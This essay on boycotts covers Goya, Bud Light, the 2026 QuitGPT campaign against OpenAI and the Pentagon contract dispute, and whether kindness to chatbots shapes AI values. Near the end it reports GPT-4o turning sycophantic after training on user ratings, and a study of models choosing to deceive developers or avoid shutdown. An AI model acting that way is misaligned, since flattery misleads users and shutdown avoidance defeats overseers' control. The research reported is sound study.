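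None of the organisers' tactics affected the share price when they announced the boycott, but prices fell as articles accumulated. The Kellogg School of Management (2011), where King works, reported that prices fell nearly 1% for each day of national coverage. That overstates his result, because in his model one more day of coverage made little difference to a typical boycott, and the losses came when a boycott stayed in the news.

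Two of his cases show that staying power matters. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, a large advocacy group, boycotted Disney over its record on hiring Latino executives. Local politicians joined in, and all the main national newspapers covered it. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its share price fell about 3.5% below the expected level, and the company eventually announced it would promote eight Latinos to senior posts. When OutRage, a small gay rights group, boycotted the toy maker Ertl because one of its designers had disparaged people with HIV, reporters soon lost interest and the share price didn't appear to move.

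The boycotts King studied date from 2005 or earlier, when boycotts were less common and newspapers had more influence. In 2017 he said he had never seen so many announced in so short a time, and wondered whether their effect was weakening because nobody can focus on one controversy for long.

### Goya and Bud Light

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more Goya products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) measured the effect using household purchase records. Boycott posts dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose by 22%, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino households, Goya's core customers, hardly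 changed what they bought. SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties.

In a published comment on the study, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) warned against generalising from Goya. Unanue had announced a large food donation on the same occasion, and Trump and his daughter Ivanka later posed with Goya products, which was in effect free celebrity advertising. Bronnenberg and Dubé also doubted that sales were the right measure. The boycotters presumably wanted Goya to discipline Unanue, and within six months its board censured him. The censure fits King's view of boycotts but is weak evidence for it, because the board acted after Unanue made new and even more controversial remarks about the 2020 election.

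The beer brand Bud Light had a long drop in sales after prominent conservatives called for a boycott in April 2023 over its social media partnership with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, found that sales were about 28% lower over the next three months than in the same period of earlier years. In the last quarter of 2023 they were still 32% lower. The brand's share of beer sales in American stores fell from more than 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The company backed away from the partnership and put the managers responsible on leave.

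Bud Light suffered much more than Goya mainly because its customers could easily switch to a similar beer. Light beers such as Coors Light and Miller Lite taste so similar that drinkers in blind tests struggle to tell them apart, and most of the loyal customers who joined the boycott moved to one of those two brands. Goya's buyers also responded to politics more when buying canned beans, which vary little between brands, than when buying its distinctive spice blends.

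Liaukonyte and colleagues add that people drink beer in company, where friends can see the label. Social drinkers were more likely to give up Bud Light than those who mostly drank in private. Bud Light's customers also spanned the political spectrum, so a large share could take offence. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), which compares the two cases, notes that no wave of supporters made up for the lost sales.

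As sales fell, shops gave Bud Light less shelf space and bars removed its taps, which reduced sales further. This probably explains why the decline in Democratic counties, smaller at first, grew over time. A boycott that lasts long enough can therefore reduce sales even to people who never joined it.

The boycotters objected to a single act by a single brand, and most of them already bought the product. Anyone hoping to repeat their success would want the same conditions, and would need a cause that does not prompt opponents to buy more. A chatbot meets some of these conditions because it has close rivals and a famous maker, but most people use it alone, where their friends cannot see which one they chose.

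### How much of a boycott others undo

Switching to a rival is easy for a boycotter, but it can also defeat the purpose. Aljoscha Janssen, an economist at Singapore Management University, studied the purchase records of 585 households that regularly bought Bud Light. According to the blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), which summarises his results, these households cut their Bud Light purchases by 34 to 37%, or about 160 ounces a month, but replaced about half of that with 70 to 90 ounces of other beer. Their purchases of wine and spirits did not change significantly, and the total amount of alcohol they bought fell by 5.5 to 7.5%.

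Whether that counts as success depends on the aim. The campaign to punish one brewer got nearly everything it wanted, but a campaign to reduce drinking would have got much less. The same is true of QuitGPT, the 2026 campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, because a subscriber who moves to another chatbot hurts OpenAI without shrinking the industry.

Price changes also offset part of a boycott's effect, even if no boycotter switches. Suppose people buy 100 units of something, and one buyer gives up one unit. Sellers have a unit left over, so they lower the price a little. At the lower price, producers make less and other customers buy more.

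Two numbers describe these responses. The supply elasticity, *Eₛ*, is the percentage by which producers cut output when the price falls by 1%. The demand elasticity, *E_d*, measures how purchases respond to price. It is negative, because people buy more when the price falls, so the formula uses its absolute value, |*E_d*|. If the price falls by *p* per cent, output falls by *Eₛ* × *p* units. Purchases fall by the one unit the boycotter gave up, less the |*E_d*| × *p* units that others add. The market settles when these two falls are equal:

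*Eₛ* × *p* = 1 − |*E_d*| × *p*

Solving for *p* gives 1 / (*Eₛ* + |*E_d*|), so the fall in total sales is:

*Eₛ* / (*Eₛ* + |*E_d*|)

With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of −0.5, total sales fall by 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, units for each unit a boycotter gives up, because other people buy an extra third of a unit. In *Compassion, by the Pound*, Norwood and Lusk (2011) calculated that when someone gives up a pound of beef, total consumption eventually falls by about 0.68 pounds. For eggs, the figure is 0.91.

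Other buyers offset little of a boycott when producers can easily change their output, and all of it when supply is fixed. If one fan skips a concert that would sell out anyway, someone else buys the ticket. The formula fits chatbots only loosely, because companies charge a fixed monthly fee and don't cut it when one customer leaves. But while computing power is scarce, a company can use what a departing customer frees up to serve someone else or train its next model. In the short run, a cancellation probably reduces a company's income more than it reduces AI use.

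### Can one purchase make a difference?

The formula gives an average over many purchases. A single shopper might object that no producer notices one missing sale. A supermarket that orders chickens by the crate, for example, will order the same number of crates whether or not one customer buys a chicken this week.

Peter Singer answered this in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), and Shelly Kagan developed the reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A customer who does not know how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and so adds 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken to the butcher's orders on average. Likewise, if a producer responds only to changes of 10,000 units, a customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a 10,000-unit change, which is still one unit on average. The same offset applies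 as before, so with the elasticities above the expected fall in sales is 0.67 units.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2019), Mark Budolfson argued that real supply chains contain stock, waste and random noise, so the chance that one purchase changes production can be far smaller than the threshold argument assumes.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A company sells a million units a month on average, and its monthly sales follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 20,000. It will close a plant that makes 10,000 units only if monthly sales drop below 900,000, which is five standard deviations below the average. The chance that one missing purchase makes the difference in a given month is then about 1 in 13 billion. Multiplied by 10,000 units, the expected effect is less than a millionth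 of a unit.

McMullen and Halteman replied in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2019), using the economics of meat production. Farmers compete on thin margins, so they cannot ignore falling demand for long. Supply chains also pass on sales information fairly efficiently, and people who buy plant-based alternatives influence what others eat. In addition, a shop's stock often only delays the effect of a lost sale instead of absorbing it. A shop that sells one fewer chicken today starts tomorrow with one more in the freezer, so it reaches the point of ordering less a little sooner.

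The threshold argument seems broadly right for goods that shops reorder constantly. Customers can't see how close a shop is to its next order, and there are many such thresholds, so a customer's expected effect should be close to the average. Budolfson's objection is stronger when a company makes a few large decisions and customers have good reason to think that none is close to a threshold. A laboratory's decision whether to train its next AI model is of this kind, since it depends more on investors than on last month's subscriptions.

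Julia Nefsky doubts that the question should depend on expected effects. In a 2011 reply to Kagan, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, she argued that a small chance of triggering a large harm does not always outweigh the benefits of an act, so his argument could not cover every case. In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), she proposed instead that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it, as long as the result might still fail to happen because too few people act in that way.

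Nefsky's account applies well to a boycott that has not yet won, and it explains why joining one need not be pointless. It is less useful for deciding how much to give up. Someone choosing between a boycott and a year of campaigning for a law still needs to estimate which is likely to do more.

### Does a good purchase excuse a bad one?

Even if a purchase does some good, it could make the buyer behave worse afterwards. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a later bad one. Moral licensing covers more than the crowding out of support for public policy, because the later act can be anything from a smaller donation to cheating at a game.

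In an early study, *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked people to write a story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words. Those who used flattering words then offered an average of $1.07 to charity, against $5.30 for those who used unflattering ones. In *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?*, Mazar and Zhong (2010) had students shop in an online store stocked mainly with either green or conventional products. Students who bought from the green store then shared less money with a stranger in one experiment, and in another were more likely to lie and steal for small sums, than those who bought from the conventional store.

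Neither finding has replicated well. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Meijers, 2014) repeated experiments from the charity paper with larger samples and found no effect in any of them. *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová, 2019) reports three attempts to reproduce the green shopping result.

The wider evidence for moral licensing looks only a little better. In 2015 Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed these data in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and used two methods to correct for this bias. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other about zero.

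There is little reason to fear that people who cancel a subscription or buy Fair Trade coffee will then behave noticeably worse, though this effect, called moral licensing, may still occur in public. Rotella, Jung, Chinn and Barclay pooled 111 experiments in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations when someone was watching the good deed, but only about 0.1 when nobody was. They had predicted this, reasoning that people who have just been seen doing good can risk some of their reputation. If they are right, a boycott that people join in front of their friends is more likely to lead to worse behavior afterwards than one they keep to themselves, although the Bud Light case suggests that it is also more likely to spread.

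## The 2026 campaign to cancel ChatGPT

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT tried to organize a boycott of OpenAI, which was a good target because it is famous and has close rivals. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused. The boycott probably helped to change that contract, but it cost OpenAI little, and most people who left seem to have moved to another frontier developer.

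### From a donation to a Pentagon contract

QuitGPT's organisers describe themselves as democracy activists, and some are anonymous. Their main complaint was political. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was also screening job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. In February QuitGPT listed other grievances, including planned advertisements and users' emotional dependence on the chatbot, but it did not mention loss of control over AI. It promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped all donations to Trump, Republicans and the industry's super PAC.

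Anthropic was meanwhile negotiating with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for its work with the department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

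On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" do as asked. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

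OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Over the weekend people posted calls to delete ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. On Monday 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. He told staff that the hurried deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Oreskovic's *After Pentagon contract, OpenAI shifts to damage control mode* (2026).

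### What the amendment changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the contract. The first version let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. That left a gap, because American agencies can lawfully buy a lot of personal data, such as phone location records. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new kinds of legal surveillance, TechRadar reported.

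The amendment closed part of the gap by adding a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and a statement that the department understands this to cover deliberate tracking with purchased data. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the department's other intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

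Lawyers found several loopholes in the new clauses. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, thought they were an improvement but said the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". For example, an agency that monitors a foreigner also collects messages from Americans who write to that person, and can say it never meant to watch the Americans. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, pointed out that "tracking" and "monitoring" might mean only activity that continues over time. On that reading, an analyst could still ask once for the names of everyone who visited a particular mosque and then booked a trip to New York.

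Neither added clause mentions intelligence agencies, so the public has only OpenAI's word for its assurance about the NSA. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled messages that week raised further questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

The amendment also left the weapons clause unchanged. That clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules as they stood in February 2026. It adds that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and the contract allows only cloud use.

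OpenAI argues that its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's old ones because it runs its own filters and places security-cleared engineers with the department. The argument has some merit, since the California court found that Anthropic had only written limits, which it could not enforce technically, and could not see directly how the department used Claude. But OpenAI's customers cannot see how the department uses OpenAI's models either. If the department broke the terms, they would depend on OpenAI to notice and give up the contract.

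The backlash almost certainly caused the amendment, since Altman reopened a deal that was three days old. It is less clear how much the cancellations contributed. The Decoder credits both the users who left and the OpenAI employees who publicly questioned the deal, and legal experts were criticising the wording at the same time. These events fit well with King's finding that press coverage influences companies more than lost sales do. The cancellations gave reporters a simple story with numbers in it, which probably mattered more than the lost revenue. OpenAI did not concede the campaign's own demand, an end to political donations.

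### Two courts on Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two statutes against it. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. The court thought the government's talk of sabotage was a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before the ban, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards. The ruling had little practical effect at first. A week later, a Pentagon official said the designation still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

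In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The California court had found that Anthropic has no access to its models once they run in a national security system. A company can still alter a model before delivering it, so this finding doesn't fully answer the majority's worry, but it leaves the majority relying heavily on distrust of one supplier.

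On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two cases will decide how severely the government can punish a company for refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which affects whether other companies dare to refuse. They will not settle whether the military may use AI in these ways, and the California court said plainly that the department can choose whichever supplier it likes. Only a rule that covered every supplier, such as an act of Congress, could prohibit both uses.

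### How many people quit

QuitGPT's own count of participants rose from 700,000 in February to 2.5 million in early March. The campaign counts anyone who shared on social media or joined through its website, according to a footnote there. Farrant, in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, similarly described an intermediate total of 1.5 million as people who had cancelled, shared a message or signed up. A few days later, MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported 2.5 million participants, of whom 1.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. The campaign may have counted cancellations separately, but more likely someone mistook the older total for a count of cancellations.

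The few direct figures for people quitting are much smaller. In February about 17,000 people had signed a pledge saying they had cancelled or would cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* put the number who had signed up to quit in the tens of thousands and also reported the site's claim of 700,000. By June the campaign was claiming four million. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) traced that total to website signatures, share counts and app usage data.

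The most quoted figure comes from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number. The figure does not measure what share of users left. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription.

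Usage fell much less. The number of daily American users of the app dropped by 13% on the Saturday and by another 5% on the Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Website visits fell further, to 17% below the previous week's level on the Sunday. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose 3% on the Monday. Lee's figures end on 3 March, so we can't tell from them whether people went back to their old habits, as Goya's new customers did within three weeks.

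### What the boycott cost OpenAI

Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, calculated OpenAI's loss from a deliberately high number of departures. If ten million people left and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and $10 million a month. He gave this as 0.33% of the company's 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion, but $10 million a month is $120 million a year, or 0.4%.

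The table repeats the calculation for two other numbers of cancellations. The lowest assumes that the same share of participants pledged to cancel in March as in February, when 17,000 out of 700,000 had done so.

| Subscriptions cancelled | Where the number comes from | Loss per month | Loss per year | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | February's share of pledges, applied to 2.5 million participants | $1.2 million | $14.4 million | 0.05% |
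| 500,000 | Alberto's scenario | $10 million | $120 million | 0.4% |
| 1.5 million | The cancellations MediaPost reported | $30 million | $360 million | 1.2% |

Even these sums are too high, because they assume that everyone who cancelled would otherwise have paid for another year. *Competition in Generative AI*, a working paper by Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao, provides the best evidence on this, using card payments by 174 million consumers up to April 2026. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20 to 45% of their subscribers over a year. If subscribers leave at a steady rate, those who quit in March would otherwise have made only about half to two-thirds of the next year's payments. This reduces the largest loss in the table from 1.2% of the target to between 0.6% and 0.8%.

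Alberto gives OpenAI 35 million individual subscribers. At the same retention rates, 55 to 80% of them would leave within a year, or between 1.6 and 2.3 million in an average month. This estimate is rough because the retention rates are American and the subscribers live all over the world. Still, 1.5 million cancellations would be about as many as OpenAI loses in a month without a boycott.

### Other reasons to leave ChatGPT

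ChatGPT was losing market share before anyone organised against it. Its share of the US mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to Alberto, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. QuitGPT cited the decline as a sign that OpenAI was vulnerable. But ChatGPT lost about 24 percentage points in a year without a boycott and would probably have kept losing share anyway, so later falls are not evidence that the campaign worked.

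Claude was also rising, from 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, according to Lee's figures. It therefore gained about a hundred places before OpenAI announced its contract. The dispute probably accounts for the last twenty or so, which are the hardest to gain. Lee thinks it may also have helped that Anthropic had just made it easier for people to import a rival chatbot's memory of them.

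The card-payment study covers the boycott weeks, but the results Lisa reports do not separate them from the rest of the period. They show that switching spikes around major model releases and that consumers increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes. Both findings help explain why leaving was easy in March, and suggest that many who left for political reasons would go back for a better model.

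### Quitting a free plan

Most of the people who left were probably not paying, and OpenAI may save money when a free user leaves because it no longer pays for their computing. If one in twenty was a paying customer, as Alberto assumes, OpenAI loses an average of about $1 a month in subscriptions for each person who leaves. If serving the average one costs more than $1 a month and advertising does not make up the difference, the company is better off in the short run. It saves the most when it loses heavy users who would never pay. If those users open free Claude accounts, Anthropic, the company the boycotters wanted to reward, bears the cost of serving them.

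Free users are still valuable to OpenAI because some will subscribe later and investors consider the total number of users when valuing the company. This mattered more by June, when OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. A free user who leaves quietly does OpenAI little harm and may even help it slightly, but a million leaving publicly at once can embarrass it in front of investors. A paying subscriber who leaves hurts it a little in either case.

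### The campaign as a measure against AI risk

The organisers chose to target one company they considered weak. In February they argued that OpenAI was losing three times what it earned, that its young and progressive users did not know about the alternatives, and that punishing one company would make other chief executives "think twice" about supporting Trump. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter, compared the campaign to the boycotts of Nestlé and Bud Light, which he thinks succeeded because they were narrow and easy to join.

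Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches information systems at the University of Sydney, argues in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing* that cancelling achieves nothing. He points out that Google and Microsoft also supply the military and that the American armed forces reportedly used Claude in Venezuela and Iran. He compares the appeal to unsubscribe with the carbon footprint, because both move blame from institutions to individuals, and would rather see governments break up dominant platforms, regulate surveillance and build public alternatives. He is right that customers had no clean option among the large companies. But "changes nothing" is too strong, given the contract amendment. His remedies will also take years, and people can cancel a subscription while supporting them.

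The campaign's most promising effect on AI risk was to offset some of the money Anthropic lost by refusing the Pentagon. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Some 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would replace that, and Alberto reports that the number of paying Claude users more than doubled in the first two months of 2026. Other companies could conclude that new customers will make up part of what they lose by taking a principled stand. But new subscriptions could not have covered all the losses Anthropic described to the appeals court, where it said the designation might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

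Anthropic could also be replaced when it refused, just as an engineer can. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, and Hegseth had told Amodei beforehand that there were many to choose from. The replacement was incomplete only because the public then pressed OpenAI for better terms. This is the best argument that the boycott and the refusal did more together than either would have done alone.

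None of this slowed the development of more capable AI. The money moved from one frontier developer to others that were also racing. In the ten-company example, customers could have the same effect as a fine if they left every company that raced and went to those that did not. QuitGPT did not consider how fast a company was developing AI, and the two large rivals it recommended, Claude and Gemini, are both made by companies in the race.

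A boycott of one chatbot may even increase the use of chatbots in general by advertising its rivals. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study summarised by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, examined app-store data on seven AI assistants from 2023 to 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market and took little from competitors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covers launches and ends before the boycott.

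A boycott of every chatbot would avoid this problem. In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called for one in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argued that the laboratories are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent and have no serious plan to manage it. His target fits the risk much better than QuitGPT's, but his boycott asks people to give up the product altogether, whereas Bud Light's drinkers could switch to another beer. A close substitute helps a boycott spread, but it also keeps the industry's total income intact.

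### From customers to candidates

By September 2026 QuitGPT's organisers had turned to elections, with a new campaign asking politicians to refuse support from Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation and is backed by Brockman and other technology investors. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists a coalition of more than 50 organisations, and its signers include Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan. Brockman's role in the super PAC remains one of the campaign's main complaints, so OpenAI's executives have evidently not met the boycott's original condition.

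The new campaign bears more directly on AI risk than the old one, because the super PAC Leading the Future is trying to influence who writes the rules. The campaign would need a few hundred legislators instead of millions of customers, but it still relies on pledges, which politicians can break. American law also bars super PACs from giving money directly to candidates. A signer can disown Leading the Future's advertisements but cannot stop them, and the group may spend its money on the signer's opponent.

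## Being kind to chatbots

Many people who worry about AI keep using chatbots but try to treat them well, for instance by saying please and avoiding insults. They give several reasons, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

The best-known argument for being kind to chatbots comes from Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's experimental laboratory, Google X. In *Scary Smart* (2021) he argued that AI learns its values from how people behave, so people who want kind machines must behave kindly. According to Shortform's summary of the book, he wants people to see themselves as the parents of a brilliant child. The Entrepreneurs' Organization reports a talk in which he compared training AI to raising Superman, whose adoptive parents were kind and gentle. In *Moral Education of AI*, the psychologist Steven Hayes makes a similar argument from his work on therapy.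 He thinks that cruelty and constant flattery both produce worse thinkers, whether human or artificial.

Some people are polite to chatbots because chatbots may have interests that abuse could harm. Others fear that being rude to machines will make them ruder to people. Still others think a powerful future AI may remember how people treated earlier systems.

Gawdat's argument and the one about a future AI's memory are the only ones in which kindness makes AI less dangerous. Both assume that what a user does in a chat can reach later models. This could happen through the conversation, the chatbot's stored memory, feedback buttons, chat logs or public text.

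### The conversation and the chatbot's memory

A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far, so an insult can change the next answer. The user alone decides what the model receives. The effect of an insult ends with the conversation because talking to a model does not change its weights.

Most experiments on prompt tone have measured accuracy, and the effects are small. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. It answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference of two questions.

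*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a larger test of GPT-4o, with 570 questions and ten runs per tone. Accuracy averaged 88.70% with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones, again a difference of about two questions. Accuracy varied by more than that among the rude runs. Answers to polite prompts were about 14% longer, averaging 1,366 tokens (words or parts of words) against 1,199.

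Other models, by contrast, tend to do slightly better when prompts are polite than when they are rude. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested prompts in different tones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Neutral or very polite prompts beat very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, mostly by small margins, though in one case very polite prompts did about two points worse than neutral ones. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses on qualities such as clarity and depth. Politeness raised average quality by up to 11%, but not in every language or model. These results have little bearing on safety, since the tests measured the quality of the models' answers rather than their values.

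Chatbot memory lets the way a user treats a chatbot carry over from one chat to the next. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users control what the chatbot remembers, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that eligible users can read, edit and delete Gemini's summary of information about them. The company designs the system that selects what to store, and the user can correct the memory or turn it off. The memory affects only that user's conversations.

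### Feedback buttons and the flattering update

Ratings come closer to what Gawdat has in mind, because companies use them in training. They can also release chats that a user meant to keep out of it. If someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on the entire conversation. X has the same rule for its chatbot, Grok. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats along with any feedback. Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

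In April 2025, ratings helped make an updated version of GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday the 25th, and the problem was clear by Sunday. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

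OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

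Suppose a company scores each chatbot answer from 0 to 1 for quality and for popularity with users. A candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If popularity counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins 0.72 to 0.58. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.60. The two tie at 37.5%. Users supply the popularity scores, but the company decides how much they count.

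OpenAI also decided to release the update because the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before launch. It later called the release "the wrong call". In its first statement, which a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

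This complicates Gawdat's argument, because the users had not been cruel. They had rewarded answers they enjoyed, and training on that feedback made the model flattering. Feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend. A user who wants to improve a model should therefore rate it honestly, which will sometimes mean giving a pleasant answer a thumbs down.

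### Chat logs

Companies also train on ordinary chats that nobody has rated. The user usually decides whether a chat is available for training, and the company decides whether and how to use it. The table gives the terms for personal accounts, including those that Meta discloses for its AI features.

| Chatbot | When the company may train on chats | How to keep chats out | What the company does to the data |
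|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unless the user opts out | Change the setting or use Temporary Chat | Reduces the personal information in it |
| Claude | If the user allows it; Anthropic may also use chats flagged for safety review to train its safeguards | Turn the setting off or use Incognito | Removes the link to the user's ID, and filters or obscures sensitive data |
| Gemini | While the "Keep activity" setting is on | Turn the setting off or use a temporary chat | Has people review some chats, without account details, and suggest better answers |
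| Grok on X | Unless the user opts out | Change the setting | X's help page describes no filtering |
| Meta AI | Chats with its AI are one of its sources | Object through a form, in the EU | Removes duplicates and low-quality material, and makes some data anonymous |

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when users opt out, their data stays in models the company has already trained. OpenAI does not train on business customers' chats by default.

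One person's share of these logs is tiny. If a billion people send an average of three messages a day, someone who sends 20 accounts for one message in 150 million. If a million such people became polite on the same day, they would change about 0.7% of the messages.

One user's chats could influence a model even if they are a tiny share of its training data, because a company can select a few chats and give them great weight. But selection also weakens the link between a user's manners and a model's. OpenAI describes training its models on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and Google's reviewers also suggest better answers. In that kind of training, the model learns to produce the answer, not the user's message. A rude message paired with a patient reply would teach the model to be patient with rude people. It might even be more useful than a polite message, which gives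 the model less practice at being patient.

### Stories about good and bad AI

Gawdat's claim is strongest for public text, which companies collect in bulk to train new models. Meta generally trains its models on trillions of tokens, including public Facebook and Instagram posts. People can choose whether to publish their writing, but the company decides what to collect, discard or repeat in training.

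In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI changes how it behaves. They trained four small models from scratch on about 500 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant could choose an acceptable act or a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned act. The researchers had written extra documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

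| Training text | Questions matched by extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
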